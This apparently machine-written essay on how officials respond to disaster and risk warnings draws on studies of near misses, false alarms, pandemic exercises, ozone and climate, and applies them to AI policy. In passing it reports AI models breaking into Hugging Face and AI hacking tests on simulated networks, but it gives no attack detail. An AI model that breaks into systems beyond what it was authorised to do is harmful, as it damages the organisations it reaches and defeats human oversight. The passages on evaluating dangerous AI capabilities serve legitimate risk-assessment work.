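Newswise's *Disaster Near Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* reports the same tendency among professional risk experts and the public, who took fewer precautions against floods and hurricanes after a near miss. The participants in these studies were not ministers or legislators deciding on a policy.

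Surviving a danger is usually weak evidence of safety. Suppose a hospital has survived five break-ins to its network without having to close. If each break-in had a 10% chance of closing it, the chance of surviving all five was 59%. If each had a 1% chance, it was 95%. The hospital's record therefore favours the lower risk by a factor of only 1.6, so a manager who feels five times safer after the five break-ins is reading too much into it.

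How people interpret a near miss affects what they do next. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. In *Close encounters*, Dillon explains that people are more likely to take precautions if the account of a near miss emphasises the harm it almost caused.

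After an incident such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, an official could conclude that the industry had handled it. A fuller account would explain what similar access could do to a hospital, but the writer would need evidence that the hospital was vulnerable in the same way. Without that evidence, describing the incident as an attack that almost closed a hospital would be as misleading as ignoring it.

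Managers can also affect whether staff notice near misses. In a study of NASA staff covered by Design World, people recognised more near misses when leaders emphasised safety and the project's importance. Better reporting helps, but staff also need to know that their managers want to hear about problems that caused no damage.

### Vividness and small probabilities

The opposite mistake, which researchers call probability neglect, is to react to how bad an outcome would be and ignore how unlikely it is. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) asked students how much they would pay to avoid various hypothetical risks. The typical student would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid a painful electric shock, the typical student would pay $7 when the chance was 1% and $10 when it was 99%, an increase of less than half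 for a shock that was 99 times as likely.

Vivid descriptions can sway professionals too. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, asked psychologists and psychiatrists whether to discharge a patient from a mental hospital. Of the clinicians told that similar patients had a 20% chance of committing a violent act, 21% refused, compared with 41% of those told that 20 of every 100 similar patients would commit one. The risk was the same, but the second wording may have made it easier to imagine a violent person.

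Many people use probabilities when they have them. In *Insurance Decision-Making For Rare Events*, Kunreuther and Pauly (2015) ran an online experiment in which participants knew the probability of a hurricane and the loss it would cause. Over several rounds, 63% made insurance choices consistent with weighing the loss by its probability. Buying insurance against a stated financial loss is much calmer than watching a chatbot explain how to make a bomb, so probability neglect may be more common after a demonstration.

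Recent evidence on messages about AI also comes from the public rather than from decision makers. *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people. Participants read news headlines that described AI as a catastrophic risk or emphasised either its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risk increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms, which remained the greater worry.

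This is some reassurance that warnings about bioweapons won't crowd out discussion of biased algorithms. But it doesn't show that the new concern was proportionate to the risk. The participants also had no budget or parliamentary timetable to consider, whereas a minister with time for only one bill has to choose between dangers.

### False alarms

People who warn about rare disasters will usually appear wrong, even if their estimates are perfect. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $100 million. It is worth taking if the chance of the loss is above 1%. A government that faces a 2% chance should therefore act every time, even though in 98 cases out of 100 the loss would not have occurred without the precaution. Officials may come to see those 98 warnings as false alarms and stop listening.

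Tornado warnings provide some of the strongest evidence that false alarms lead to deaths. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Simmons and Sutter studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that, other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation rise in that share increased expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%.

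Other studies find that false alarms have little or no effect. In July 1996, people in South Carolina evacuated before Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. As Dillon recounts, Dow and Cutter found that these unnecessary evacuations played only a minor role in people's decisions when Hurricane Fran approached later that year. In *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed more than 4,000 residents of the south-eastern United States. The actual share of a county's tornado warnings that were false did not predict whether residents said they took shelter, and residents had little idea what that share was.

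These results may conflict less than they seem to. Simmons and Sutter counted casualties but did not observe what people did when they heard a warning. The survey recorded what people said they did, and they may have acted less responsibly than they said. Frequent false alarms probably do some harm, at least for tornadoes, but a single one probably does not destroy people's willingness to respond.

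Stating the probability of an event may limit the trust lost through false alarms. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, had participants decide whether to salt a town's roads before a cold night. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms made no significant difference to whether participants followed the advice they were given. Adding the probability of freezing improved their compliance and decisions. Someone told there is a 30% chance of ice has less reason to feel misled if the night is mild.

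All four studies tested members of the public, and each concerned a danger that either arrives or doesn't within days. An official who acts on an AI warning may not learn for years whether it was right. The official may also have used public money and political favours to respond. A false alarm could therefore reduce the official's trust in the next warning more than it would for someone who only had to shelter in a basement for ten minutes, though nobody seems to have measured this.

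### Voters and prevention

An official may believe a warning and still have good career reasons to work on something else. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared disaster spending with votes in more than 3,000 American counties at the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The president's party gained votes where the government spent more on disaster relief, an estimated one additional vote for about every $27,000. Spending on preparedness, such as flood protection, had no detectable effect on votes.

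They also estimated that $1 of preparedness prevented about $7.37 of damage within a single four-year election cycle. They put the total benefit at about $15 per dollar, after allowing for interest and the gradual wear of things like flood barriers. These estimates are uncertain, and the standard error they report implies a 95% range of roughly $1.60 to $13 for the first. An additional dollar would probably achieve less than the average one, since governments tend to fund the most urgent projects first. Preparedness still looks like a bargain, but from 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent about $195 million a year on it and $3.05 billion a year on relief.

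Voters in this study rewarded relief paid directly to individuals, but not shared benefits such as clearing debris. This is bad news for AI policy, because voters receive no direct payment when a government tests a model or requires DNA suppliers to screen orders.

In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argue that voters do care about preventing disasters. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021, and 69% wanted the government to prioritize prevention over relief, while 20% preferred relief. A follow-up in 2023, after concern about Covid had faded, gave similar results. Respondents also rated imaginary governors seeking re-election. Raising spending on prevention increased a governor's support 3.3 times as much as raising spending on relief, even though respondents knew that both meant higher taxes and cuts elsewhere.

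People can support prevention in a survey without giving anything up, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. Since 1990, voters had approved 82% of the disaster prevention referendums that state legislatures put to them, compared with 75% of all referendums put to them by state legislatures. Only 11 were on prevention, so voters approved nine where about eight would be typical. This is decent evidence that voters don't punish prevention, but not that they prefer it to other good causes.

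Both studies could be right if voters like prevention but seldom hear about it. The survey told people what each governor had done, but real voters are much more likely to hear about a relief payment than a stronger levee. Officials also misjudge what voters want. In *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022) surveyed state legislators and the public, and found the public equally interested in preparedness and relief. The 2035 Initiative's brief on that study, *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, reports that legislators follow what they think voters want but remain more willing to spend on relief.

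Communication can fix this part of the problem. Short, who co-wrote the 2024 study, tells officials in Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) that a backlash is unlikely if the spending is not wasteful, has support from both parties and comes with an explanation of the losses it would avoid. Support from both parties may become harder to get for AI. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, which draws on a survey of 129 state legislators, notes that early American AI policy seemed bipartisan and asks whether it will stay that way.

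### When prevention works

Even an attentive voter would struggle to tell whether prevention had worked, because a government would probably reach the next election without a major human-caused epidemic whether or not it had strong safeguards. By the surveyed biosecurity experts' estimates, if AI let half of non-experts make influenza virus, the chance of a four-year term with no such epidemic would be about 95% without strong safeguards and 98% with them.

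The safeguards would draw complaints straight away, from DNA suppliers about paperwork and from AI companies about delayed products. If an epidemic happened anyway, opponents could say the safeguards had failed. An official who expects to leave office in three years therefore has a reason to postpone the decision, even if they fully believe the warning.

A disaster can increase support for prevention for a while. In January 2005, experts described California's flood defences as a "ticking time bomb". Voters approved $4.1 billion for flood control the next year, after Hurricane Katrina had flooded New Orleans. But Healy and Malhotra also describe how the government began improving New Orleans's levees after a hurricane in 1965 and planned to finish by 1978. The work was still unfinished when Katrina hit in 2005.

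Public concern about flooding appears to have faded after Hurricane Katrina. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters ranked flood and hurricane protection as their top concern. The two questions differed, so the real fall was probably smaller. The decline still suggests that officials who want to use public attention after an AI incident should have a proposal ready before it happens.

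Governments can make some prevention visible. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States invested heavily in airport security, which every passenger can see. For AI, a health department could publish the number of suspicious DNA orders that suppliers had stopped, and a cybersecurity agency could publish the number of hospital systems it had repaired before anyone attacked them. Officials could take credit for this work, though the counts wouldn't prove that it had prevented a disaster. An agency could also inflate its count by treating harmless orders as suspicious.

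### What communication can and cannot fix

Better communication can help most when officials have misunderstood something. They may overlook how small a trial was, treat a lucky escape as proof of safety or wrongly believe that voters dislike prevention. A writer can correct each of these mistakes in a sentence or two. The Brazilian experiment suggests that such corrections can change policy when the remedy is cheap and the official has the power to order it. Mayors who could not run again were about as likely to adopt the letters as those who could, so electoral rewards do not seem to have mattered much for such an easy decision.

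A brief is more useful when it goes to someone who can act on it. A finding about hospital networks, for example, helps an official who can pay for repairs next month more than a legislator who can only ask about them at a hearing. Even a clear brief cannot give a minister legal powers the minister lacks, or make a DNA screening law popular with the companies that have to pay for it.

When officials understand the danger but gain nothing by acting, their incentives have to change. A legislature could require a minister to respond publicly to a serious test result within 30 days and to give reasons for any decision to do nothing. The minister could no longer quietly postpone the decision, and would have a written defence if a reasonable precaution later looked unnecessary. A reserved budget for preparedness would also help, because an agency would not have to take the money from a more popular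 programme.

Even a modest political reward for acting early could bring large benefits. Healy and Malhotra estimate that if the political reward for disaster preparedness were about an eighth of the reward for relief, the government would spend roughly $1 more per person on preparedness. At 2000 population levels, that would cost about $291 million and produce a net benefit of about $4 billion. This calculation assumes that the extra projects would be as good as the existing ones, and nobody has a comparable estimate for AI.

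## What early warnings about pandemics, ozone and climate achieved

In 1987, governments agreed to limit a profitable group of chemicals before scientists had established how much they were damaging the ozone layer. Most voters would never notice the benefit. Officials also received early warnings about pandemics and climate change, but did much less in response. The remedy for ozone damage was cheaper, fewer companies had to change, and governments had agreed in advance to revisit the rules, though the ozone warning was not clearly better worded than the others.

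### Dark Winter and the smallpox vaccine

On 22 and 23 June 2001, current and former American officials simulated a smallpox attack at Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington. Former senator Sam Nunn played the president. Over the exercise's 13 fictional days, smallpox spread from Oklahoma City to 25 states and 15 other countries, according to the Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter*. The players watched mock television reports. They had 12 million doses of vaccine for 280 million people.

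The organisers wanted to shock influential people in Washington. Tara O'Toole, who helped design the exercise, told Pitt Med, the University of Pittsburgh's medical magazine, that it "succeeded magnificently". The magazine reports that she and others briefed Vice President Dick Cheney in September 2001, and that the government ordered new vaccine within the week.

The government's own chronology gives the exercise less credit. According to HHS (2001), the US health department, the first order came nine months before Dark Winter:

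| Date | Step | Doses |
|---|---|---|
| September 2000 | Contract for new vaccine by 2004 | 40 million |
| September 2001 | Same contract enlarged, with delivery by late 2002 | 54 million |
| November 2001 | Second contract, at $2.76 a dose | 155 million |
| Under study in November 2001 | Diluting 15.4 million old doses | At least 77 million |

The September change added 14 million doses and brought delivery forward by more than a year. The much larger November order, worth about $428 million, came after the 11 September attacks and the anthrax letters that followed. Pitt Med concedes that few people had heard of Dark Winter before September, and that most who had were not very alarmed.

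Nobody can separate the effect of the exercise from that of two real attacks, but the exercise probably helped by giving frightened officials something specific to buy. The vaccine existed, a company was already under contract to make it, and the November order cost about $1.50 per American. The organisers also had a well-placed colleague in D.A. Henderson, who had founded the Johns Hopkins centre that helped run Dark Winter and by November was directing the health department's preparedness office.

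The exercise may also have exaggerated the shortage, and an exercise can make a mistaken assumption as memorable as a real gap. Pitt Med reports that most of the old doses turned out to be useless, but HHS found that they had kept their potency and that early tests supported diluting them to one-fifth strength.

The response was still proportionate. HHS bought enough vaccine for everyone but decided not to vaccinate the public in advance, because it judged the risk of an outbreak to be substantially lower than the risk of serious complications from the vaccine.

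### Exercises that changed little

In Exercise Cygnus, in October 2016, more than 950 people from the British government, the health service and other bodies spent three days responding to an imaginary influenza pandemic that would cause 200,000 to 400,000 deaths. *Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK's public inquiry into Covid-19, describes what happened after the exercise.

Cygnus produced 22 detailed lessons and the conclusion that the UK's preparations were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". When a committee of ministers discussed pandemic influenza in February 2017, nobody mentioned this conclusion. The ministers set up a board of officials to follow up, but their own committee never met again. The board did not meet for a year from November 2018, as the government moved staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal.

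Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the inquiry that learning about the board had been "reassuring" because it suggested the work was being done. Ministers who are reassured by a board's existence may not check what it has completed.

In June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons remained incomplete across the UK. Hallett gives no count for the start of that year, but officials had presumably completed no more than eight by then. Scotland had done better, with eight still incomplete when Covid arrived. In England, the finished work included a draft emergency bill and some planning for large numbers of deaths, but not the plans for extra capacity in hospitals and social care, which would cost far more to carry out.

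Preparations for leaving the EU were only part of the reason the board missed its deadline. Hallett finds that it would have missed it anyway, and one official had complained about a lack of resources as early as August 2017. There were also few outsiders who had read the lessons and could press for action. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, obtained the Cygnus report only in 2020, after another body went to court.

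Completing all 22 lessons would still have left a large gap, because Cygnus began in the seventh week of the simulated pandemic and nobody practised stopping the virus from spreading. In February 2017 the ministers asked for work on "more radical measures" to control transmission, but the board's plan left that work out. No British exercise before 2020 rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown.

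The United States ran a similar exercise, Crimson Contagion, in August 2019. It involved 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals. The imaginary influenza made 110 million Americans ill and killed 586,000, according to Pulse's *Before virus outbreak a cascade of warnings went unheeded*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) found that the department had no way to assign tasks to other departments, that it would need more than $10 billion immediately, and that the country could not make enough masks, syringes or vaccines.

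The report's covering message is dated 9 December 2019, a few weeks before the world learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan. The report's handling instructions limited it to people who needed to know and required them to lock up unattended copies. It became public in September 2020 through a freedom of information request.

Officials apparently acted on none of Crimson Contagion's findings in time. According to GAO's *Biodefense* (2021), HHS and the Federal Emergency Management Agency told auditors they had been unable to address the findings before responding to Covid. Four months is too short to build mask factories, so this case alone is weak evidence that officials ignore exercises.

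GAO counted 74 exercises on biological threats from 2009 to 2019 that involved more than one federal department or agency. In 19 reports on exercises and real outbreaks, it found 155 problems that cut across departments, including 54 with coordinating a response and 52 with sharing information. No group routinely compared the reports to find out why the same problems kept coming back. GAO did not use a representative sample or check whether agencies had fixed each problem. But these recurring problems support the argument in Think Global Health that Crimson Contagion exposed a failure going back twenty years rather than the neglect of one administration.

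In September 2019, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an independent group convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank, published a warning to the whole world. *A World at Risk* described "a very real threat" of a respiratory pandemic that would kill 50 to 80 million people and wipe out nearly 5% of the world economy. It correctly identified the kind of disease, and its projected death toll was within a factor of four of the 22 million excess deaths that Hallett cites for Covid.

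The Board listed seven urgent actions and set progress indicators for September 2020, when the pandemic was already well under way. It could not have known how little time it had, but its headline warning gave no annual probability, and it asked heads of government "in every country" to commit money. A finance minister could agree with the warning and still leave the spending for the next budget.

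### The best-prepared countries

In October 2019, researchers published the first Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on their readiness for epidemics. The United States ranked first with 83.5 out of 100, and the UK second. The average score was 40.2, and the main finding was that most of the world was unprepared. But in February 2020, President Donald Trump held up the ranking at a press conference as evidence that the United States was ready.

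British ministers were complacent too. The Covid inquiry found in a later report that they had failed to appreciate the scale of the threat. According to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*, the widely held view that the country was well prepared made this worse, as did "misleading assurances" from the health department.

Researchers soon compared countries' scores with how they fared against COVID‑19. Prasiska, Osei and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Health Security Index and Its Role in Shaping National COVID‑19*, reviewed 20 such studies, 12 of which examined mortality. Seven found that countries with higher scores had more deaths, three found that they had fewer, and three found no relationship. One study is counted twice because its result reversed during the pandemic.

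Countries that scored higher on the Global Health Security Index (GHSI) tended to report more Covid deaths per person, but this doesn't show that preparation causes deaths. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse in COVID-19* attributes most of the pattern to misclassified deaths, and to older populations and earlier outbreaks in the high-scoring countries. Suppose that Covid kills 100 of every 100,000 people in a well-prepared country that records 90% of the deaths, and 150 of every 100,000 in a poorly prepared country that records 30%. Official figures will show 90 deaths per 100,000 in the first country and 45 in the second, so the better-prepared country's death rate will look twice as high.

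*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* adjusts death rates for unrecorded deaths and age. In the reported figures, a 10% higher preparedness score was associated with a death rate about 3% higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After adjustment, it was associated with a death rate about 10% lower (95% interval from no difference to 19.5% lower). Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that among major EU countries and the UK, the correlation between scores and death rates was 0.52 early in the pandemic, had disappeared by the end of 2020 and was −0.55 by July 2021.

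The index therefore probably measured something useful, but it was a poor guide to how a particular government would perform. Prasiska and colleagues point out that it did not account for political leadership. Even in a country with excellent laboratories, a leader can contradict the scientists.

### Ozone

The ozone warning began as a theory. In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published *Stratospheric Sink for Chlorofluoromethanes*. It concerned CFCs, gases used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they last for decades and drift up into the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light breaks them apart there and releases chlorine, which attacks ozone:

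Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom is unchanged after destroying ozone and can repeat the cycle many thousands of times. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer, so people could easily understand why losing it would matter.

Before anyone had measured a loss of ozone, the company Johnson Wax stopped using CFCs in its sprays in 1975, the US government banned most aerosol uses in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway imposed limits. These early steps were cheap because pumps, roll-on sticks and other propellants could replace CFC sprays. CFCs in refrigerators were harder to replace, and the use of CFCs in other products kept growing.

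The science then seemed to become less alarming. The US National Academy of Sciences repeatedly estimated how much ozone the world would eventually lose if emissions continued:

| Year of estimate | Eventual loss of ozone |
|---|---|
| 1976 | About 7% |
| 1979 | 16.5% |
| 1982 | 5–9% |
| 1984 | 2–4% |

An official who followed these figures had good reason to relax in 1984. The next year, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by about a third. None of the standard models had predicted this, because they left out reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles in extreme cold.

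When twenty-four countries signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, scientists were still arguing over whether chlorine, air currents or solar activity had caused the Antarctic ozone hole, and had not established that ozone was declining over populated areas. That same month, researchers using aircraft flown from Chile found that ozone fell where chlorine monoxide rose, but they announced this only after the signing. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, maintained in *Ozone Diplomacy* that because nobody knew what had caused the hole, it had not determined the treaty's terms. The hole still very likely added to the political pressure.

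The protocol required industrial countries to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. This was not enough to stop the gases from accumulating. In the mid-1980s the air contained roughly 400 parts per trillion of CFC-12, one of the most common CFCs. CFC-12 has a lifetime of about 100 years, so around 4 parts broke down each year. The concentration was still rising by about 17 parts a year, so emissions must have been adding about 21. Halving emissions would still have left the concentration rising by 6 or 7 parts a year, and stabilising it required a cut of about 80%.

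The Montreal Protocol worked because governments had agreed to review its limits from 1990 and at least every four years after that. Few delegates would have accepted a total ban in 1987, but they could accept a modest limit that would be reviewed. In March 1988 an international panel of scientists reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere as well. Governments agreed in 1990 to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 industrial countries moved the date to 1996.

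Industry eventually made agreement easier. The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. In the 1970s it ran newspaper advertisements questioning the theory that CFCs damage the ozone layer, and around 1980, when further regulation looked unlikely, it cut back its research on substitutes. In 1986 it came out in favour of international limits. It had indicated that it could supply substitutes in about five years if there was a market for them. The prospect of regulation was one reason to develop the substitutes, which are often given as the reason regulation succeeded.

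A few large chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, so governments knew whom to regulate. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that had not joined, which gave producers less reason to move there.

### Climate

Climate scientists gave their warning earlier and repeated it for longer. In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson's science advisers wrote in *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment* that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels might cause "measurable and perhaps marked changes in climate" by 2000. They discussed only one remedy, scattering reflective particles over the oceans at about $500 million a year, and did not suggest burning less fuel. This left a president who took the warning seriously with almost nothing to do except pay for research.

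By 1979 scientists could put a range on the danger. A panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the Earth by 1.5°C to 4.5°C, with 3°C as the most likely figure. Calling this figure S, the eventual warming from a rise in carbon dioxide from C₀ to C is:

ΔT = S × log₂(C / C₀)

Carbon dioxide has risen from about 280 parts per million before industrialisation to about 425, enough to cause eventual warming of about 0.6 times S, the warming from a doubling. Charney's range for S therefore implies 0.9°C to 2.7°C of eventual warming at today's concentration. The effects would range from a nuisance in some places at the low end to a disaster in many at the high end.

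A government might reasonably have asked for a narrower range before spending heavily, but it would have waited decades for one. The IPCC, the climate panel, still gave a likely range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C in 2013, and narrowed it to 2.5°C to 4°C only in 2021. The foreword to Charney's report had warned that a "wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late".

On 23 June 1988, during a heatwave and drought, James Hansen of NASA told a Senate committee that there was only about a 1% chance that the recent warming was a natural fluctuation. The testimony made front-page news. Many climate scientists thought Hansen had gone further than the evidence allowed. In its first report, in 1990, the IPCC expected unequivocal detection of human-caused warming to take a decade or more. By 1995 it had found a "discernible human influence" on climate. Hansen turned out to be right about the cause,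 but that doesn't show that the evidence in 1988 justified 99% confidence.

Governments set up the IPCC that same year, though they had been planning it before Hansen spoke. In 1992 they signed a climate convention that promised action but set no binding limits on emissions. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60% higher than in 1990.

Cost is probably the main reason the response to climate warnings differed from the response to ozone warnings. Spray cans were easy to replace, but in 1988 almost every power station, car and steelworks depended on fossil fuels. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that the United States expected large gains from the ozone treaty even if it acted alone, while it expected the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate to cost it more than it gained. Ozone and climate differed in many other ways, including the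 number of companies involved, so comparing these two cases can't show how much each difference mattered.

### Understatement and manufactured doubt

In *Climate Change Prediction: Erring on the Side of Least Drama?* (2013), Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues reviewed comparisons of past climate projections with later observations. They found signs that scientists had more often underestimated important changes than overestimated them, even though scientists who warn about a danger are often accused of exaggerating it.

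One of their main examples is the IPCC's 2007 projection that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The projection left out any future acceleration in the flow of the ice sheets because scientists could not yet model it well. The IPCC stated this openly, but many readers would remember 59 centimetres as the worst case. Leaving out a poorly understood process in effect assumes that it will contribute nothing.

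Brysse and colleagues suggest that scientific culture encourages low estimates. Scientists value restraint, and may think less of a colleague who makes a dramatic claim that turns out wrong than of one whose estimate was too low. Brysse and colleagues rely mostly on selected cases in climate and ozone research, and they acknowledge some overestimates. Hansen's central projection from 1988 was one, largely because it assumed higher emissions of methane and CFCs than actually occurred, partly because of the Montreal Protocol.

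While climate scientists worded their findings cautiously, some companies paid to make those findings seem less certain. The Global Climate Coalition, an American lobby group backed by oil, coal, car and other companies, campaigned against binding limits on emissions from 1989 to 2002. Its own technical advisers wrote in an internal 1995 paper that the scientific basis for the greenhouse effect was "well established and cannot be denied". Under a 1998 plan drafted at the American Petroleum Institute, victory would come when average citizens recognised uncertainties in climate science.

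Campaigns to magnify doubt about climate change were effective partly because they rarely needed to invent anything. The range of estimates was wide, so a lobbyist could accurately quote the lower end and leave out the upper end, which was just as consistent with the evidence. Scientists can make this harder by stating what would be worth doing even if the low estimates are right. CFC producers also magnified doubt for more than ten years and still lost, so such campaigns can't fully explain slow action on climate.

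### Where the comparison with AI fails

AI changes much faster than any of these hazards did. Thirteen years passed between Molina and Rowland's paper and the Montreal Protocol, and CFC molecules did not become more destructive in that time. About eight months after AI models first carried out a complete attack on one of AISI's simulated networks, they defeated a harder one. A review every four years was frequent enough for ozone, but several generations of AI models would appear between such reviews.

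Molina and Rowland could publish every detail of their theory without helping anyone to destroy ozone, whereas a detailed account of how a model helped with a virus might help an attacker. Attackers can also adapt to defences by switching to a different model or target. But unlike chlorine, they can be deterred. HHS hoped that a large stock of vaccine would discourage anyone from using smallpox as a weapon.

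Independent scientists could check the earlier warnings. The British Antarctic Survey measured ozone from its own station, and anyone with the right instrument could measure carbon dioxide. Oil companies ran their own climate research, but they could not stop others from measuring the atmosphere. AI developers, by contrast, control access to their unreleased models and decide how long outsiders can test them. If a developer finds a dangerous capability during training, others may have no way to discover it.

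The remedies also differ. Governments could ban CFCs and keep the benefit, because refrigerators cool food just as well without them. Hacking skill has no harmless substitute, because attackers can use any version of it that defenders can. Governments may still be able to control who gets a model first.

AI resembles the CFC industry in that only a few companies build the most capable models, so a government knows which companies to contact. That advantage shrinks each time a developer releases the weights of a capable model. In AISI's hacking tests, open models were only four to seven months behind closed ones.

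### What still applies

Officials can act on an uncertain warning if the first step is modest and they have already agreed to reconsider it. This approach isn't specific to ozone, but it requires that officials can tighten a rule in time, so an AI rule would need a review within months, or whenever a new result came in. Officials should be able to loosen the rule at that review as well, or companies will have reason to treat every modest step as permanent.

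Cygnus suggests that a finding needs an owner, a budget, a deadline and someone outside the department who can see whether the work is done. Hallett recommends that governments publish a report within three months of every civil emergency exercise and an action plan within six. Publishing the Cygnus findings this way would have made it harder for a minister to feel reassured just because a board existed, though it would not by itself have paid for extra hospital capacity. The same timetable would suit a serious test result about AI, with hazardous details removed.

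The index gives officials a reason to be cautious about scores. A developer with an excellent safety policy may still rush to release a dangerous model, much as a country with excellent laboratories may respond late to an epidemic. Officials can learn more from the record of how a developer has acted under pressure, such as whether it has ever delayed a release.

Evaluators should also state what they left out and which way it probably biases the result. The ozone models of 1984 and the sea-level projection of 2007 both omitted a process that could only make things worse. An AI test that uses weak tools or stops early likewise understates the danger. Some omissions overstate it, such as leaving defenders out of a simulated network, so neither a lower nor a higher estimate is always the more cautious one.

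Pandemic exercises are weaker evidence for vivid warnings than they appear. Dark Winter is the most celebrated, but its apparent success coincided with two real attacks, and a vaccine was already on order. Cygnus and Crimson Contagion were larger and had equally clear findings, but far less action followed. An evaluator with limited time would probably do better to find an affordable first step for policymakers than to make the demonstration more frightening.

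### The false alarms nobody remembers

All these lessons come from warnings that people still talk about, mostly because the danger was real. In 1976 an American soldier died of an influenza strain similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country, and more than 40 million people received the vaccine. The pandemic never came, and the government stopped the programme that December after some of those vaccinated developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare form of paralysis.

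Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who investigated the episode for the health department, found that experts' private estimates of the chance of a pandemic had ranged from about 2% to 20%. Nobody had given the president such a figure. Making and storing the vaccine may well have been sensible at those odds, but giving it to everyone before the virus had spread was much harder to justify. In 2001, HHS kept those two decisions separate for smallpox.

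Cases like this rarely appear in lists of ignored warnings, which makes warnings look more reliable than they are. Suppose experts issue 100 serious warnings and ten come true. If people remember nine of those ten but only nine of the 90 false alarms, half of the warnings they remember will have been right. Judging from those, they would give the next warning a 50% chance of being correct, when the true rate was 10%.

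The figures are invented because nobody seems to have a complete list of warnings. A government could start one by recording every formal warning it receives about a severe danger, with the stated probability, the deadline and the action requested, before anyone knows the outcome. After ten years it could see which sources had been right, which remedies had been worthwhile and how often it had ignored a warning without harm following.

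## Secrecy, commercial interest and trust in the messenger

On 2 December 2026, American security agencies warned that AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the encryption now in use. The agencies did not name the encryption methods or publish any evidence, so anyone deciding whether to act on the warning had to judge how far to trust its sources. These were AI companies with products to sell and an intelligence agency that both protects and breaks codes.

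### What to publish and whom to tell

Someone with a dangerous finding can release only part of it. They can reveal that a danger exists, how large it is, the general method behind it, or a recipe that others could follow. The encryption warning revealed very little beyond the danger's existence:

| Part of the finding | What people can do with it | Who needs it | Encryption weaknesses, December 2026 |
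|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Start preparing, if there is a remedy | Everyone at risk | Public |
| Size: which systems, how badly, how soon | Decide what to protect first and how much to spend | Ministers, legislators, operators of the systems | Mostly secret |
| Method | Check the claim and design a specific fix | Engineers and independent reviewers | Secret |
| Recipe | Repeat the attack | A few testers, if anyone | Secret, if one exists |

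Officials mostly need to know that a danger exists and how large it is, while attackers need the method, so secrecy and good policy conflict less than people often assume.

But just knowing that a finding exists can help an attacker. Suppose a hostile state could spend $50 million on an AI search for a weakness worth $200 million to it. If it thinks the search has a 10% chance of success, the expected gain is $20 million and the search isn't worth the money. If it then learns that two companies have succeeded and raises its estimate to 50%, the expected gain becomes $100 million and the search is worthwhile. This invented example shows why an evaluator should have a remedy to offer before announcing that a danger exists.

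How long the details stay dangerous depends on the remedy. A software flaw is mostly harmless once users have installed the fix. New encryption protects new messages, but not old ones that spies have already recorded. A recipe for a virus stays dangerous as long as people are vulnerable to it, so evaluators may have to withhold the recipe indefinitely.

Details of an attack are much safer to publish when nobody depends on the system it targets. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that Claude Mythos Preview helped find, one on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and one on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

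Publication also lets outsiders check a claim. The blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that anyone can run the HAWK attack on a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the secret keys. The AES result is harder to check because it is a subtler speed-up. A computer-checked proof helps, but a specialist still has to confirm that the theorem states the right thing.

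A company with a complete attack could prove that it works without revealing the method. An independent cryptographer could encrypt a random message, and the company could send back the decrypted text. This test would not work for a partial weakness, which may be all the companies had in December.

### The cryptography dispute

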